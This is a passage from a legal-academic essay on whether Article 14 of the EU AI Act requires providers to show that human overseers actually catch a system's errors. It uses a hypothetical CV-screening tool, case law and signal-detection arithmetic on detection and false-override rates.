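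A more serious difficulty is that the provider can learn a lot about people it does not control. Car makers do not choose who drives their cars, but they can find out whether ordinary drivers notice a warning light. Similarly, the software firm can find out whether twenty reviewers, working at the pace in its own instructions, notice wrong rejections on its screen, even though it cannot know whether a particular reviewer will be tired on a given day. If the twenty reviewers miss the wrong rejections, the cause is probably something the firm controls.

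Griesel and Matschak observe that the deployer's ability to oversee the system also suffers if the provider picks the wrong measures or builds them badly. They are uneasy that the Act's risk management rules only require providers to give "due consideration" to what deployers can be expected to know. Providers can meet that duty easily, apparently without investigating anything.

The argument from control is therefore a strong objection to an outcome-based test for providers, but it barely applies to a performance test, because the provider sets the conditions of the trial.

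The argument also has the awkward consequence that nobody has to ensure that errors are caught. Providers would only have to supply oversight features, and deployers would only have to assign suitable people and support them under Article 26. Parliament's text would have given deployers a broader duty, so far as they control the system, to provide overseers with the resources for effective supervision, but that wording did not survive the negotiations either. The firm's lawyers could accept this consequence and reply that the Act deals with the remaining harm in another way.

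### 4. Systems that comply and still present a risk

Under Article 82, a market surveillance authority may evaluate a high-risk system and find that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk within a set period. It informs the Commission and the other Member States, and the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

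Article 82 would make little sense if every harm proved a breach. If a provider breached Article 14 whenever an overseer missed a harmful error, Article 82 would cover only harms that no overseer could have prevented, and nothing in its text limits it to those.

Decision No 768/2008/EC, the EU's template for product laws, contains a nearly identical clause, which lawmakers have copied into one product law after another. Probably no one weighed its implications for Article 14, so an opponent could object that the clause has nothing to do with human oversight. This does not defeat the argument, because lawmakers who adopted the template also adopted its logic, in which an inspector checks separately whether a product meets the requirements and whether it is dangerous.

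Article 82 applies only after the authority has found that the system complies, so it does not help determine whether the system complies. If the authority doubts that reviewers can effectively oversee the screening tool, the firm cannot answer by citing Article 82, because the tool's compliance is still in dispute.

Article 82 does make the design-based reading easier to accept. Even if an authority accepted the firm's checklist, it could still order the firm to redesign a screen if reviewers using it caught no errors. The firm would have to pay for the redesign but would not be in breach.

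Tristan Radtke draws a related argument from the GDPR in a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025). Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. In Radtke's view, it entitles people subject to such a decision to have a human assess it afresh. The AI Act, by contrast, is meant to improve the process by which people and systems reach decisions, and requires "less control over the result, but more over the process". Real human influence over an individual decision therefore has to come partly from the GDPR and can't be expected from Article 14.

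That division leaves gaps. The GDPR rule has exceptions, such as consent, and it does not apply when a human has substantial influence on the decision. A reviewer who reads every CV carefully but is poor at spotting the tool's mistakes would probably have such influence. The rejected applicant would then have no claim to a fresh decision under Article 22, and on the design-based reading the provider would not have breached Article 14 either. Radtke notes that national contract and tort law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive may still provide compensation for some AI system errors.

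### 5. Legal certainty

A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU law requires penalties to rest on rules clear enough for people to know which acts or omissions will make them liable. Article 14 sets no minimum share of wrong rejections that reviewers must reverse, so a provider's lawyers could argue that no company could have known, when it put its tool on sale, that the threshold was 95% and not 90%.

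The strict outcome-based test is the least predictable for providers. A provider would learn whether it had complied only after the supermarket chain's reviewers had done their work, perhaps years after the sale, and reading the law more carefully could not have prevented a breach.

Scholars of Article 14 share some of this concern. Laux and Ruschemeier find that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias creates legal uncertainty, because awareness is an internal state and a single bad decision seldom proves bias. According to a 2024 notice from TU Dresden, *Neue Veröffentlichung "Menschliche Aufsicht in der KI-VO"*, the German lawyers Sven Hetmank and Philip Meinel critically examine how far Article 14 offers clear and comprehensible requirements.

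But the design-based test is also vague, because a provider cannot foresee with certainty which features will be judged "appropriate and proportionate". Only a fixed checklist would give complete certainty, and Article 14 does not contain one. Paragraph 4 mostly lists things people must be able to do, without specifying the features that would enable them.

EU courts also tolerate considerable vagueness in the law. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped other companies run price cartels. The consultancy did not trade in the affected markets and argued that it could not have foreseen that the cartel ban covered it. The court held that a law can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it, especially a professional company used to acting cautiously. Judges may also clarify a rule gradually, provided the result was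 reasonably foreseeable.

The lawyers could fairly distinguish that case, because deciding whether a ban covers a cartel's organiser is a matter of interpreting words, while choosing between 90% and 95% would mean inventing a number. This is a good argument against fining a provider for missing a threshold that nobody had announced, but a weaker one against ordering it to improve the system, since such an order is meant to fix future problems rather than punish past conduct. The argument hardly helps a provider that collected no evidence, because a company required to sell a system people "can" effectively oversee could foresee being asked how it knew they could.

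### Where the commentators stand

Radtke comes closest to endorsing the modest conclusion. He writes that the duties in Articles 14 and 26 "arguably do not include the flawless performance" of oversight by the people assigned to it. In his view, neither the deployer nor the overseer is responsible under the Act for failures of oversight if nobody made mistakes in selecting the overseer or designing the oversight. He compares this to a German rule that makes employers liable for choosing or supervising their workers badly, citing Dienes, another German commentator on the Act.

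The proviso about design is important, and Radtke takes it seriously. He writes that providers' obligations depend on how effective the measures are for oversight while the system is operating. He considers the threshold high even though lawmakers diluted the requirements. He also doubts that instructions alone can overcome automation bias, because overcoming it depends on effective methods that someone first has to develop and put into practice. None of this suggests that a provider may just supply a warning without asking whether it works.

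Griesel and Matschak read Article 14 as regulating technical and organisational arrangements while leaving providers and deployers the greatest possible leeway. This matches much of the design-based reading, but they find it "more than questionable" whether such flexibility suits high-risk systems. They also hold that any oversight measure must be suitable for helping to prevent or minimise risks, so a feature does not count merely because it is present.

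Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, calls the oversight requirement in the Commission's proposal the first general and sharply worded one in European law. But she points to gaps in it and to the implications of trusting providers too much to secure the infrastructure for oversight. In criticizing how much the law leaves to providers, she does not endorse a reading that would leave them even more.

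Radtke also cites Martini's chapter on Article 14 in a German commentary on the Act, which contrasts the provider's obligation under Article 14 with the individual right in the GDPR. This contrast establishes that the provider owes the duty, but not what the provider must do to fulfil it.

Laux and Ruschemeier consider and reject the argument that a provider only has to enable awareness of automation bias and is not responsible for whether overseers actually become aware of it. They argue that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, and that the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures achieved their goal. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification.

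However, they go further than the objection needs when they suggest that automation bias could itself be evidence that a provider had failed in its duty. Since the deployer controls many of the causes, one overworked reviewer's bias is weak evidence about the provider's design. A trial would be better evidence. Suppose the software firm shows its warning to half of a group of reviewers, and they confirm just as many wrong rejections as the other half. The firm could still rely on all five premises to deny responsibility for the errors that the supermarket's reviewers later miss. But to count the warning as an oversight feature, it would have to maintain that the warning had enabled reviewers to resist automation bias, even though it made no difference in the firm's own trial.

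## The argument that oversight must work in fact

Suppose the firm sold its screening tool even though the warning had made no difference in the trial. A market surveillance authority that wanted to act against the firm would need a reading of Article 14 under which supplying a useless warning is not enough. It could argue from four premises:

1. Paragraph 1 requires a system that people can "effectively" oversee, and "effectively" must add something to "oversee".
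2. Oversight exists to deal with risks that the Act's other requirements leave behind, and EU courts prefer a reading under which a rule achieves its purpose.
3. Article 9 obliges providers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to test for compliance with Article 14 before sale.
4. The Court of Justice, applying the GDPR, has looked at how far a decision depended on an automated score in practice, and not only at who formally made it.

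These premises could support either of two tests. Under the performance test, the firm must show before sale that representative reviewers catch the tool's errors. Under the outcome-based test, the firm complies only if the supermarket chain's reviewers catch those errors in use. This is a much heavier burden because the firm does not employ those reviewers.

### 1. The word "effectively"

Without the word "effectively", paragraph 1 would still require a system that people can oversee, and an override, a display of reasons and a manual might meet that requirement. The authority would argue that the lawmakers added the word because they wanted oversight that works.

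Laux and Ruschemeier rely on this word when they hold providers responsible for whether overseers actually become aware of automation bias. The word does not appear in the list in paragraph 4, but the paragraph's opening justifies applying it there. The provider must enable overseers "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". The five abilities in the list are therefore means to effective oversight, and a warning that leaves overseers no more alert does not serve that end.

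The firm's lawyers could repeat that "can" and "enabled" describe an ability, not its successful use. They might add that *Recital 73* says only that people "can oversee" the system's functioning. But a recital cannot remove the word "effectively" from the article it explains. This one also calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, that guide overseers in deciding "if, when and how to intervene", which an override button alone does not do. The argument about ability is stronger, but it defeats only the outcome-based test and not a performance test, which measures that ability.

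Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require effective measures that make automation bias less likely, but they find that the Act "unnecessarily limits" the measures against this bias to raising awareness. They conclude that if awareness proves insufficient, the requirement of effective oversight would oblige providers and deployers to adopt proportionate, evidence-based measures against the bias. This duty is hard to derive from the item on automation bias, which mentions only awareness. Paragraph 1 is a better basis, because reviewers could fully understand automation bias and still confirm every wrong rejection, and their oversight would then be ineffective.

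Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement empirically, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to bear the cost. Their alternative to testing every product is a checklist of causes and remedies, based on current research and verified by psychologists, which would be a strict design-based test. The word "effectively" therefore rules out a checklist that only records which features are present, and it supports asking for evidence that they work. A performance test is the most direct way to get that evidence, but the word alone does not make it compulsory.

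### 2. The purpose of oversight

Paragraph 2 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the other requirements are met, so the reviewer is the last safeguard for qualified applicants whom the tool rejects. If she notices none of these mistaken rejections, oversight has not served its purpose, even if the provider has supplied many oversight features.

This is relevant because of the EU principle of *effet utile*, French for "useful effect". The Court of Justice applied it in *Case C-434/97* (2000), a dispute over a tax on strong alcoholic drinks. The court held that when a provision is open to several interpretations, it must prefer the one that ensures the provision "retains its effectiveness". According to *Interpretation of EU Law*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Max-EuP 2012, practical effectiveness often seems to be the court's main objective in interpreting EU law.

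The firm's lawyers could correctly answer that Article 14 would have a useful effect even if providers only had to supply features, because it would still keep a system without a working override or stop button off the market. But the parts of paragraph 4 on understanding, awareness and interpretation would achieve very little, because a provider could comply with them by supplying a manual, even if no reviewer learned anything from it.

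*Effet utile* also has limits, which Koen Lenaerts, then Vice-President of the Court of Justice, and José Gutiérrez-Fons explain in *To Say What the Law of the EU Is* (2013). Judges can rely on purpose and context when the wording is ambiguous, but they cannot use purpose to override the literal meaning of clear and precise wording, because people must be able to rely on the text and judges must not take over the legislature's role.

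One of their examples is *Unión de Pequeños Agricultores*, in which the court considered who may ask it to annul an EU act. The treaty required that the act concern the person "individually", which kept many people out of court. The court accepted that it should interpret this condition in light of the right to effective judicial protection, but held that it could not set the condition aside. Only the Member States could do that, by amending the treaty, and they later relaxed the condition in the Treaty of Lisbon.

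An outcome-based test would run into the same limit. Purpose can help explain the ambiguous word "effectively", but "can be effectively overseen" does not mean "is effectively overseen", and "shall aim to prevent" does not mean "shall prevent". According to *Putting a Leash on the Court of Justice*, an article in the *European Journal of Legal Studies*, the prevailing German and Austrian view is also that interpretation cannot go beyond what the words could mean.

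A law's purpose can also support the more lenient reading. Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons recount *Stauder* (1969), a case about a scheme that let people on social assistance buy butter cheaply. The German version of the Commission's decision and one other required a coupon showing the buyer's name. The remaining versions required only a coupon referring to the person concerned. The court chose the more lenient reading because it was enough to ensure that the butter reached the right people.

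The firm's lawyers could rely on *Stauder* to argue that Article 14 requires nothing more than features if those features are enough to minimise the risk. But they would then have to show that the features are enough, and the firm's own trial suggests that at least one is not. The argument from purpose therefore supports the performance test even when the provider makes it.

### 3. Residual risk and testing

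The authority's best argument comes from outside Article 14. Article 9, on risk management, requires a provider to identify the risks of its system, take measures against them and repeat the process throughout the system's life. *Article 8*, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires providers to take this process into account when ensuring that they meet the other requirements, including human oversight.

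Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, if needed, training. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

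Human review is an obvious control to cite in that judgement, but its value depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 qualified applicants in a year. If reviewers catch 90% of these errors, 20 people are still denied an interview; if they catch 30%, 140 are. A provider that writes "human review" in its risk file without estimating the detection rate has established only that between 0 and 200 qualified applicants will be denied an interview.

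The number of errors could even exceed 200, because reviewers can also reverse correct recommendations. The tool correctly recommends inviting the other 9,800 qualified applicants. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of them, they add 196 errors to the 20 they missed, for a total of 216, compared with 200 for the tool alone.

In general, if the tool makes E wrong rejections and C correct invitations, and reviewers catch a share d of the former and wrongly reverse a share f of the latter, the number of qualified applicants who end up rejected is

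E × (1 − d) + C × f.

Reviewers reduce wrongful rejections only if they correct more of them (E × d) than they add (C × f). If they detect 90% of the tool's wrongful rejections, they add more than they correct once they wrongly reject more than about 1.8% of the people the tool correctly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier warn of this overcorrection, which the Act may encourage by naming only the opposite bias, automation bias.

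A provider cannot assume that human review lowers the risk. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann argues that the phrase "judged to be acceptable" implies a reasoned justification. The provider should be able to explain why the remaining risks are minor, or why safeguards and benefits outweigh them. He compares this with the rule in safety engineering that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reduction would take grossly disproportionate effort. He also treats over-reliance as a foreseeable misuse that providers must anticipate, such as when a busy doctor trusts a diagnostic tool too much. A provider that relies on reviewers as a safeguard without knowing whether they over-rely on the tool has not justified judging the remaining risks acceptable.

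The firm could claim no benefit from human review, and then it would not need evidence about reviewers to satisfy paragraph 5. But it would have to state in its risk file that 200 wrongful rejections a year are acceptable even if nobody catches any of them, which would be a bold claim.

Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to an express duty to test how overseers perform. Under paragraph 6, testing must ensure that high-risk systems comply with "the requirements set out in this Section", which covers Articles 8 to 15 and so includes Article 14. Paragraph 8 requires the provider to complete testing before sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose. For a tool that screens job applicants, a threshold might be that reviewers working at the recommended pace reverse at least 85% of wrong rejections while wrongly rejecting no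 more than 1% of the applicants correctly recommended for interview.

As with the child-resistant cap, whether people can effectively oversee a system depends on how they behave with it. The firm's lawyers would object that these paragraphs require tests of systems, not of people. An engineer could press the stop button a thousand times and require it to work at least 999 times, which is also a probabilistic threshold and is the right test for the button. But that test doesn't show whether people can oversee the system effectively. Paragraph 5 already requires providers to consider the knowledge and training they can expect of the deployer and the context in which it will presumably use the system, so they cannot treat the reviewers as irrelevant to the product.

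The lawyers could make a narrower objection based on Article 9(3), which limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This may exclude errors that reviewers make because their employer has cut staff, but it still covers errors caused by a confusing screen. The provider may need to watch people use the screen to discover that problem.

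Testing each feature separately may not be enough either. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together* that explanations of a system's output can increase an overseer's trust in the system even while it is malfunctioning. They criticise the Act for considering only the benefits of transparency. Article 9(4) partly addresses this criticism by requiring providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact. If showing reasons in the screening tool makes reviewers more willing to accept wrong rejections, the provider will not discover this by checking that the display works.

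A harder problem is who sets the threshold. Article 9 contains no figure, so the firm could choose a detection rate of 30% and pass its own test. The authority could reply that 30% is not appropriate to the purpose of screening applicants, but it would have no official figure to cite. Langer and colleagues observe that standards and quality thresholds suit requirements such as output accuracy, but that traditional compliance methods cannot easily address effective human oversight.

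Proportionality also limits how much testing the authority can demand. Teichmann suggests that a tool for screening CVs might justify simpler oversight, such as an override and periodic audits, than one that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. But he cites recital 64 of the Act, under which providers' measures should be "proportionate and effective". A provider of a lower-risk tool could reasonably run a smaller trial, or rely on good research into very similar tools, but would find it harder to justify having no evidence.

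Article 9 strongly supports the performance test because it requires testing before sale against thresholds set in advance. For the same reason, it gives little support to an outcome-based test. It also allows an acceptable level of residual risk, so not every missed error can be a breach. Under Article 9, data from actual use are used to reassess risks, and the article sets no detection rate that deployers' staff must achieve.

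### 4. What happens in practice

The authority's last premise comes from a case about credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman the court called OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

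In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit scoring could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though the bank formally made the decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the scoring.

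The court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the special rules on automated decisions, while the bank generally lacked the information to explain the score. The AI Act's division between provider and deployer could leave a similar gap, since the firm knows more about the screening tool's weaknesses but the supermarket chain makes the decisions. Because the court looked beyond the bank's formal role, it might also find an override that nobody uses inadequate.

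One weakness of the analogy with SCHUFA is that the parties agreed the scoring was automated, so the court did not have to decide how much human review would have been enough. Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment as emphasising that human involvement must be significant and capable of influencing the outcome, which is plausible but goes beyond what the court had to decide.

The court also considered how much influence the score had, which is different from whether anyone caught its errors. Suppose a perfect reviewer handled the 10,000 qualified applicants in the earlier example. She would reverse only the 200 wrong rejections, so she would still agree with the tool 98% of the time. An authority that saw only the rate of agreement might conclude that she was accepting the tool's decisions without checking them.

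Laux and Ruschemeier argue from SCHUFA that a provider and a deployer could both meet their duties on automation bias and the result could still be an automated decision under the GDPR. They explain that the court considered the entire process of granting a loan, whereas the AI Act addresses only the design decisions of the provider or deployer. If they are right, this partly helps the provider, because a finding that the tool in practice decides who gets an interview would not by itself prove a breach of Article 14.

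An earlier case on air passenger data, C-817/19, dealt more directly with human review, but the court's requirement was closer to a design-based test. Corrêa and colleagues report that the court held that Member States must give the officials who review automated matches "clear and precise rules capable of providing guidance and support". They do not mention any requirement that the officials catch a certain share of errors.

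The SCHUFA judgment supports looking at practice when assessing human involvement, but it does not establish either test under Article 14. It is the only one of the four premises based on what happened in actual use. The court used that evidence to classify the score, and it did not hold SCHUFA responsible for mistakes that bank employees failed to notice.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the GDPR and the AI Act more directly. They distinguish a person who acts as a "gate", whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision, from one who acts as a "switch" and can correct a process that would run without them. They write that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, is about whether a human was present in the chain of decision. They read Article 14 of the AI Act as being about whether the human was an effective overseer, which requires systematic preparation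 and a real capacity to monitor and intervene. By their definition, that capacity is meant to reduce the risks from AI substantially.

No recommendation takes effect at the supermarket chain until the reviewer confirms or reverses it. Baum and Laux argue that this does not make her an overseer, since someone can approve every case without exercising any judgement. Overseeing the tool is a separate role, and combining the two creates conflicts and a risk of automation bias. One of their remedies is to have an independent person look for patterns across many decisions. The firm could tell the chain in its instructions to appoint such a person, who might notice after a month that the reviewer had not reversed any recommendations.

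That would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that her oversight was ineffective. Baum and Laux point out that someone who watches carefully and never intervenes may still be doing the job, because she would have stopped a defective output if there had been one. Her effectiveness depends partly on what she would do in cases that have not arisen, and only planting errors can test that before the tool makes real ones.

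The paper does not make a full legal argument for the performance test, since Baum and Laux state that they do not aim to interpret the Act's own terms. Laux also co-wrote the article on automation bias, so the two works are not independent support for the same reading. Baum and Laux also acknowledge that it is hard to specify a threshold for effective oversight when there is no ground truth for "safe enough". An authority that accepted their account would still have to decide how many of the 200 mistaken rejections the reviewers must be able to correct.

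## How to measure whether overseers catch errors

The authority would have to decide what to count before choosing that number. A useful test has to count both the errors that reviewers catch and the correct recommendations they overturn.

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard method for counting both misses and false alarms. It grew out of tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, where an operator can miss an aircraft or report one that isn't there. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. The "signal" the overseer has to notice is an error in the system's output, which can be an inaccuracy or an unfairness.

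### Hits, misses and false alarms

With the CV-screening tool, the review of each file has one of four outcomes:

- a hit, if the tool was wrong and the reviewer reverses its recommendation;
- a miss, if the tool was wrong and she confirms it;
- a false alarm, if the tool was right and she reverses it;
- a correct confirmation, if the tool was right and she confirms it.

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that overseers catch (hits), and the false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they override (false alarms).

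Suppose the tool makes 10,000 recommendations in a year and 4% of them are wrong. Reviewers reverse 30% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the correct ones.

| | Reviewer reverses | Reviewer confirms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool was wrong | 120 hits | 280 misses | 400 |
| Tool was right | 192 false alarms | 9,408 correct confirmations | 9,600 |

Review raises the total number of errors from 400 to 472, because 280 of the tool's errors remain and the reviewers add 192 of their own. The reviewers overturn only one in fifty correct recommendations, but there are so many correct recommendations that these mistakes outnumber the 120 errors they catch.

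A detection rate as low as 30% is plausible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

The previous section's condition for wrongful rejections also works for errors in both directions. If p is the tool's error rate, and d and f are again the detection rate and the false override rate, reviewers correct a share p × d of all outputs and spoil a share (1 − p) × f. They reduce the total number of errors only if the first share is larger, which means that

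d / f > (1 − p) / p.

With an error rate of 4%, the right-hand side is 0.96 / 0.04, or 24. The reviewers' ratio is 30 / 2, or 15, so they do more harm than good. To break even, they would have to catch 48% of errors at their current false override rate, or cut that rate to 1.25%.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the tool improves. If the tool were wrong 10% of the time, the required ratio would be 9, and the same reviewers would reduce 1,000 errors to 880. If it were wrong 1% of the time, the required ratio would be 99, and they would increase 100 errors to 268. An update that makes the tool more accurate can therefore result in reviewers adding more errors than they correct, even if they work exactly as before.

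Whether 472 errors count as a failure depends on the baseline. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two possible criteria for success: people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people working without it. If the chain's reviewers would make 600 errors without the tool, 472 errors meet the second criterion but not the first.

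The first criterion fits Article 14 better, because paragraph 2 concerns risks that arise when the system is in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Neither definition binds a court, but both require more than counting the errors that overseers catch.

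### When one kind of error is worse

The total of 472 treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed error costs M and a false override costs F, the condition becomes

d / f > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M).

If a missed error does twice as much harm as a false override, the required ratio falls from 24 to 12, and the reviewers' ratio of 15 is high enough. Counting each false override as one unit of harm, the tool alone causes 800 units and the reviewed tool causes 752. These reviewers reduce total harm if a missed error is more than 1.6 times as harmful as a false override.

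In recruitment, the harm depends mainly on the direction of the error. Rejecting a qualified applicant denies that person a chance at a job, while inviting an unqualified one wastes an interview. Suppose all 400 of the tool's errors are wrongful rejections and overseers correct 120 of them, leaving 280. If the 192 false overrides all give interviews to unqualified people, the number of wrongful rejections stays at 280. If they all take interviews away from qualified people, it rises to 472. The detection rate and the false override rate are the same in both cases, so a test should report errors in each direction separately.

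Someone also has to decide how much each error matters. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that overcorrection costs the deployer money and may violate the rights of the people concerned. A provider trying to combat automation bias could cause overcorrection by making overseers doubt correct outputs. It could instead design for the lowest expected harm from errors, although Laux and Ruschemeier think this would go beyond what the provision on automation bias requires.

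### Sensitivity and response bias

Reviewers can raise their detection rate either by getting better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, which psychologists call greater sensitivity, or by becoming more willing to override on the same evidence, which is a change in response bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, warns that a single accuracy score cannot separate these two changes, although they have opposite implications for design.

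The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the chain's reviewers, d′ is −0.52 − (−2.05), or about 1.53. A reviewer who could not distinguish errors from correct outputs at all would score zero.

Response bias is how much doubt a reviewer needs before overriding. In the next table, sensitivity stays at 1.53 and only response bias changes. The table uses the theory's simplest model, in which the reviewer's doubt follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones.

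| Willingness to override | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9.5% | 0.2% | 384 |
| As in the example | 30% | 2% | 472 |
| High | 80% | 25% | 2,440 |

If an authority's only requirement were a detection rate of 80%, it would approve the last group of reviewers, even though they make the results about six times worse than the tool alone. A provider could produce such reviewers by warning them at every login that the tool is often wrong, without improving its screen.

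The first row shows the best these reviewers can do if all errors count equally. They override very rarely, which removes only 16 of the 400 errors. To do much better, they need greater sensitivity. If they caught 60% of errors and wrongly overrode 0.5% of correct outputs, d′ would be about 2.8 and 208 errors would remain.

The provider can influence sensitivity through what it shows the reviewer. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can monitor successfully only if they have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If the screen doesn't show the dates of an applicant's parental leave, even a suspicious reviewer cannot tell that the tool has misread the leave as a gap in employment.

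*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) finds that the way an AI system presents its support can also change people's response bias, or how much evidence they require, even when measures such as accuracy and agreement with the AI do not reveal the change. Domain expertise did not prevent this effect. A trial should therefore report both the detection rate and the false override rate, which together are enough to calculate sensitivity and response bias.

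### How many errors a trial needs

A trial can only estimate these rates, and a small one can be misleading. Suppose the provider wants to show that reviewers catch more than 80% of errors. It plants 14 wrong recommendations among the files, and the reviewers catch all of them. If their true detection rate were 80%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.8^14, or 4.4%, and if the true rate were lower, the chance would be smaller. Because 4.4% is below the customary limit of 5%, the result supports a rate above 80% with 95% confidence. Catching 13 out of 13 would not be enough, because the chance would be 5.5%.

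*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that an AI model working alone seldom passes a test item meant for people. Its formula requires 29 perfect results to show a rate above 90% and 59 to show a rate above 95%.

Reviewers who miss some errors can still pass if the trial is larger. Suppose they catch 45 of 50 errors. If their true detection rate were 80%, they would do at least this well 4.8% of the time, so the result narrowly supports a rate above 80%. Catching 44 (88%) would not, because they would do at least that well about 10% of the time.

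The small trial can also fail providers whose reviewers are good. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors on average have only a 23% chance of finding all 14, but about a 62% chance of passing a trial with 50 errors and a pass mark of 45. A provider that is confident in its tool therefore has good reason to pay for the larger trial.

The provider also has to limit false overrides. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors made by a tool with a 4% error rate, they reduce total errors only if they overturn fewer than 3.3% of its correct recommendations. A trial could give seven reviewers 50 files each, two of them with wrong recommendations, for a total of 14 wrong recommendations and 336 correct ones. If the reviewers caught all 14 errors and overturned no more than five correct recommendations, the provider could conclude, separately and with 95% confidence each, that the detection rate is above 80%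 and the false override rate is below 3.3%. At two minutes per file, each reviewer would need an hour and forty minutes.

These calculations assume that each error is a separate, representative test. The trial would show little about other errors if all seven reviewers saw the same two, and little about the other reviewers if one gifted reviewer read all 350 files. The result applies only to the group as a whole, because two errors per person are far too few to judge an individual.

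The provider should set the pass mark before the trial. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that, without concrete standards, a company could claim in hindsight that almost any form of oversight was the best possible.

The test must also define what counts as catching an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI-generated ratings of teaching videos, experts agreed less with planted errors than with correct ratings, but revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors. If an AI system wrongly recommends rejecting an applicant, a reviewer's private doubt helps the applicant only if the reviewer reverses the recommendation.

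### Why planted errors can flatter reviewers

Planting errors saves a lot of work. If the provider used ordinary files and the tool's error rate was 4%, it would need about 1,250 files to get 50 errors. At an error rate of 1%, it would need about 5,000. Someone would also have to work out the correct answer for every file to find those errors, whereas the provider already knows where it planted errors.

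People look for things differently when they expect to find them, so making errors common to save more time, for instance by planting them in half of the files, could change how overseers search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of baggage. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently change. In some earlier experiments cited in the paper, rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

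Caruso and colleagues acknowledge that small studies may have exaggerated the average effect, and reading CVs differs from searching images. Still, the signal detection model shows how large the distortion could be. If a trial in which half the recommendations were wrong made the chain's reviewers, with a d′ of 1.53, equally ready to confirm or reverse, they would catch 78% of the errors, compared with 30% at work. Their false override rate would also rise from 2% to 22%, so reporting both rates would expose the distortion.

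Planted errors can improve the performance they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Some students also saw 50 extra displays, scattered among the ordinary ones, that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays helped by making Ts seem more common, and that they helped mainly with the kind of target they contained.

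Many countries require something similar at airports, where software inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags to monitor the screeners. If the supermarket chain planted errors every week, its reviewers might become more alert. But if the provider planted many errors in its trial and its customers planted none, the trial would overstate how well reviewers perform at work. It is safest to make errors about as rare in the trial as they are in normal use, as in the example with two errors in every 50 files.

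The planted errors should also resemble real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors to test AI reviewers of research papers, gives as its most important limitation that the planted errors may not be representative, because nobody knows which kinds are most common in real papers. The mix of errors could also greatly change the CV results. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious errors, such as overlooking a driving licence, but only 20% of subtle ones, such as misreading a career break. A trial with equal numbers of each would show a detection rate of 57.5%. If 90% of the tool's real errors are subtle, reviewers would catch only 27.5% of errors in use.

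A provider can reduce this problem by reusing real errors from its accuracy tests instead of inventing new ones. Even then, the trial will omit any kind of error the provider has not discovered.

### When there is no agreed correct answer

All these calculations need a ground truth. In the CV example, the fixed requirements in the job advertisement provide it. When the error is discrimination, people may disagree about the correct answer.

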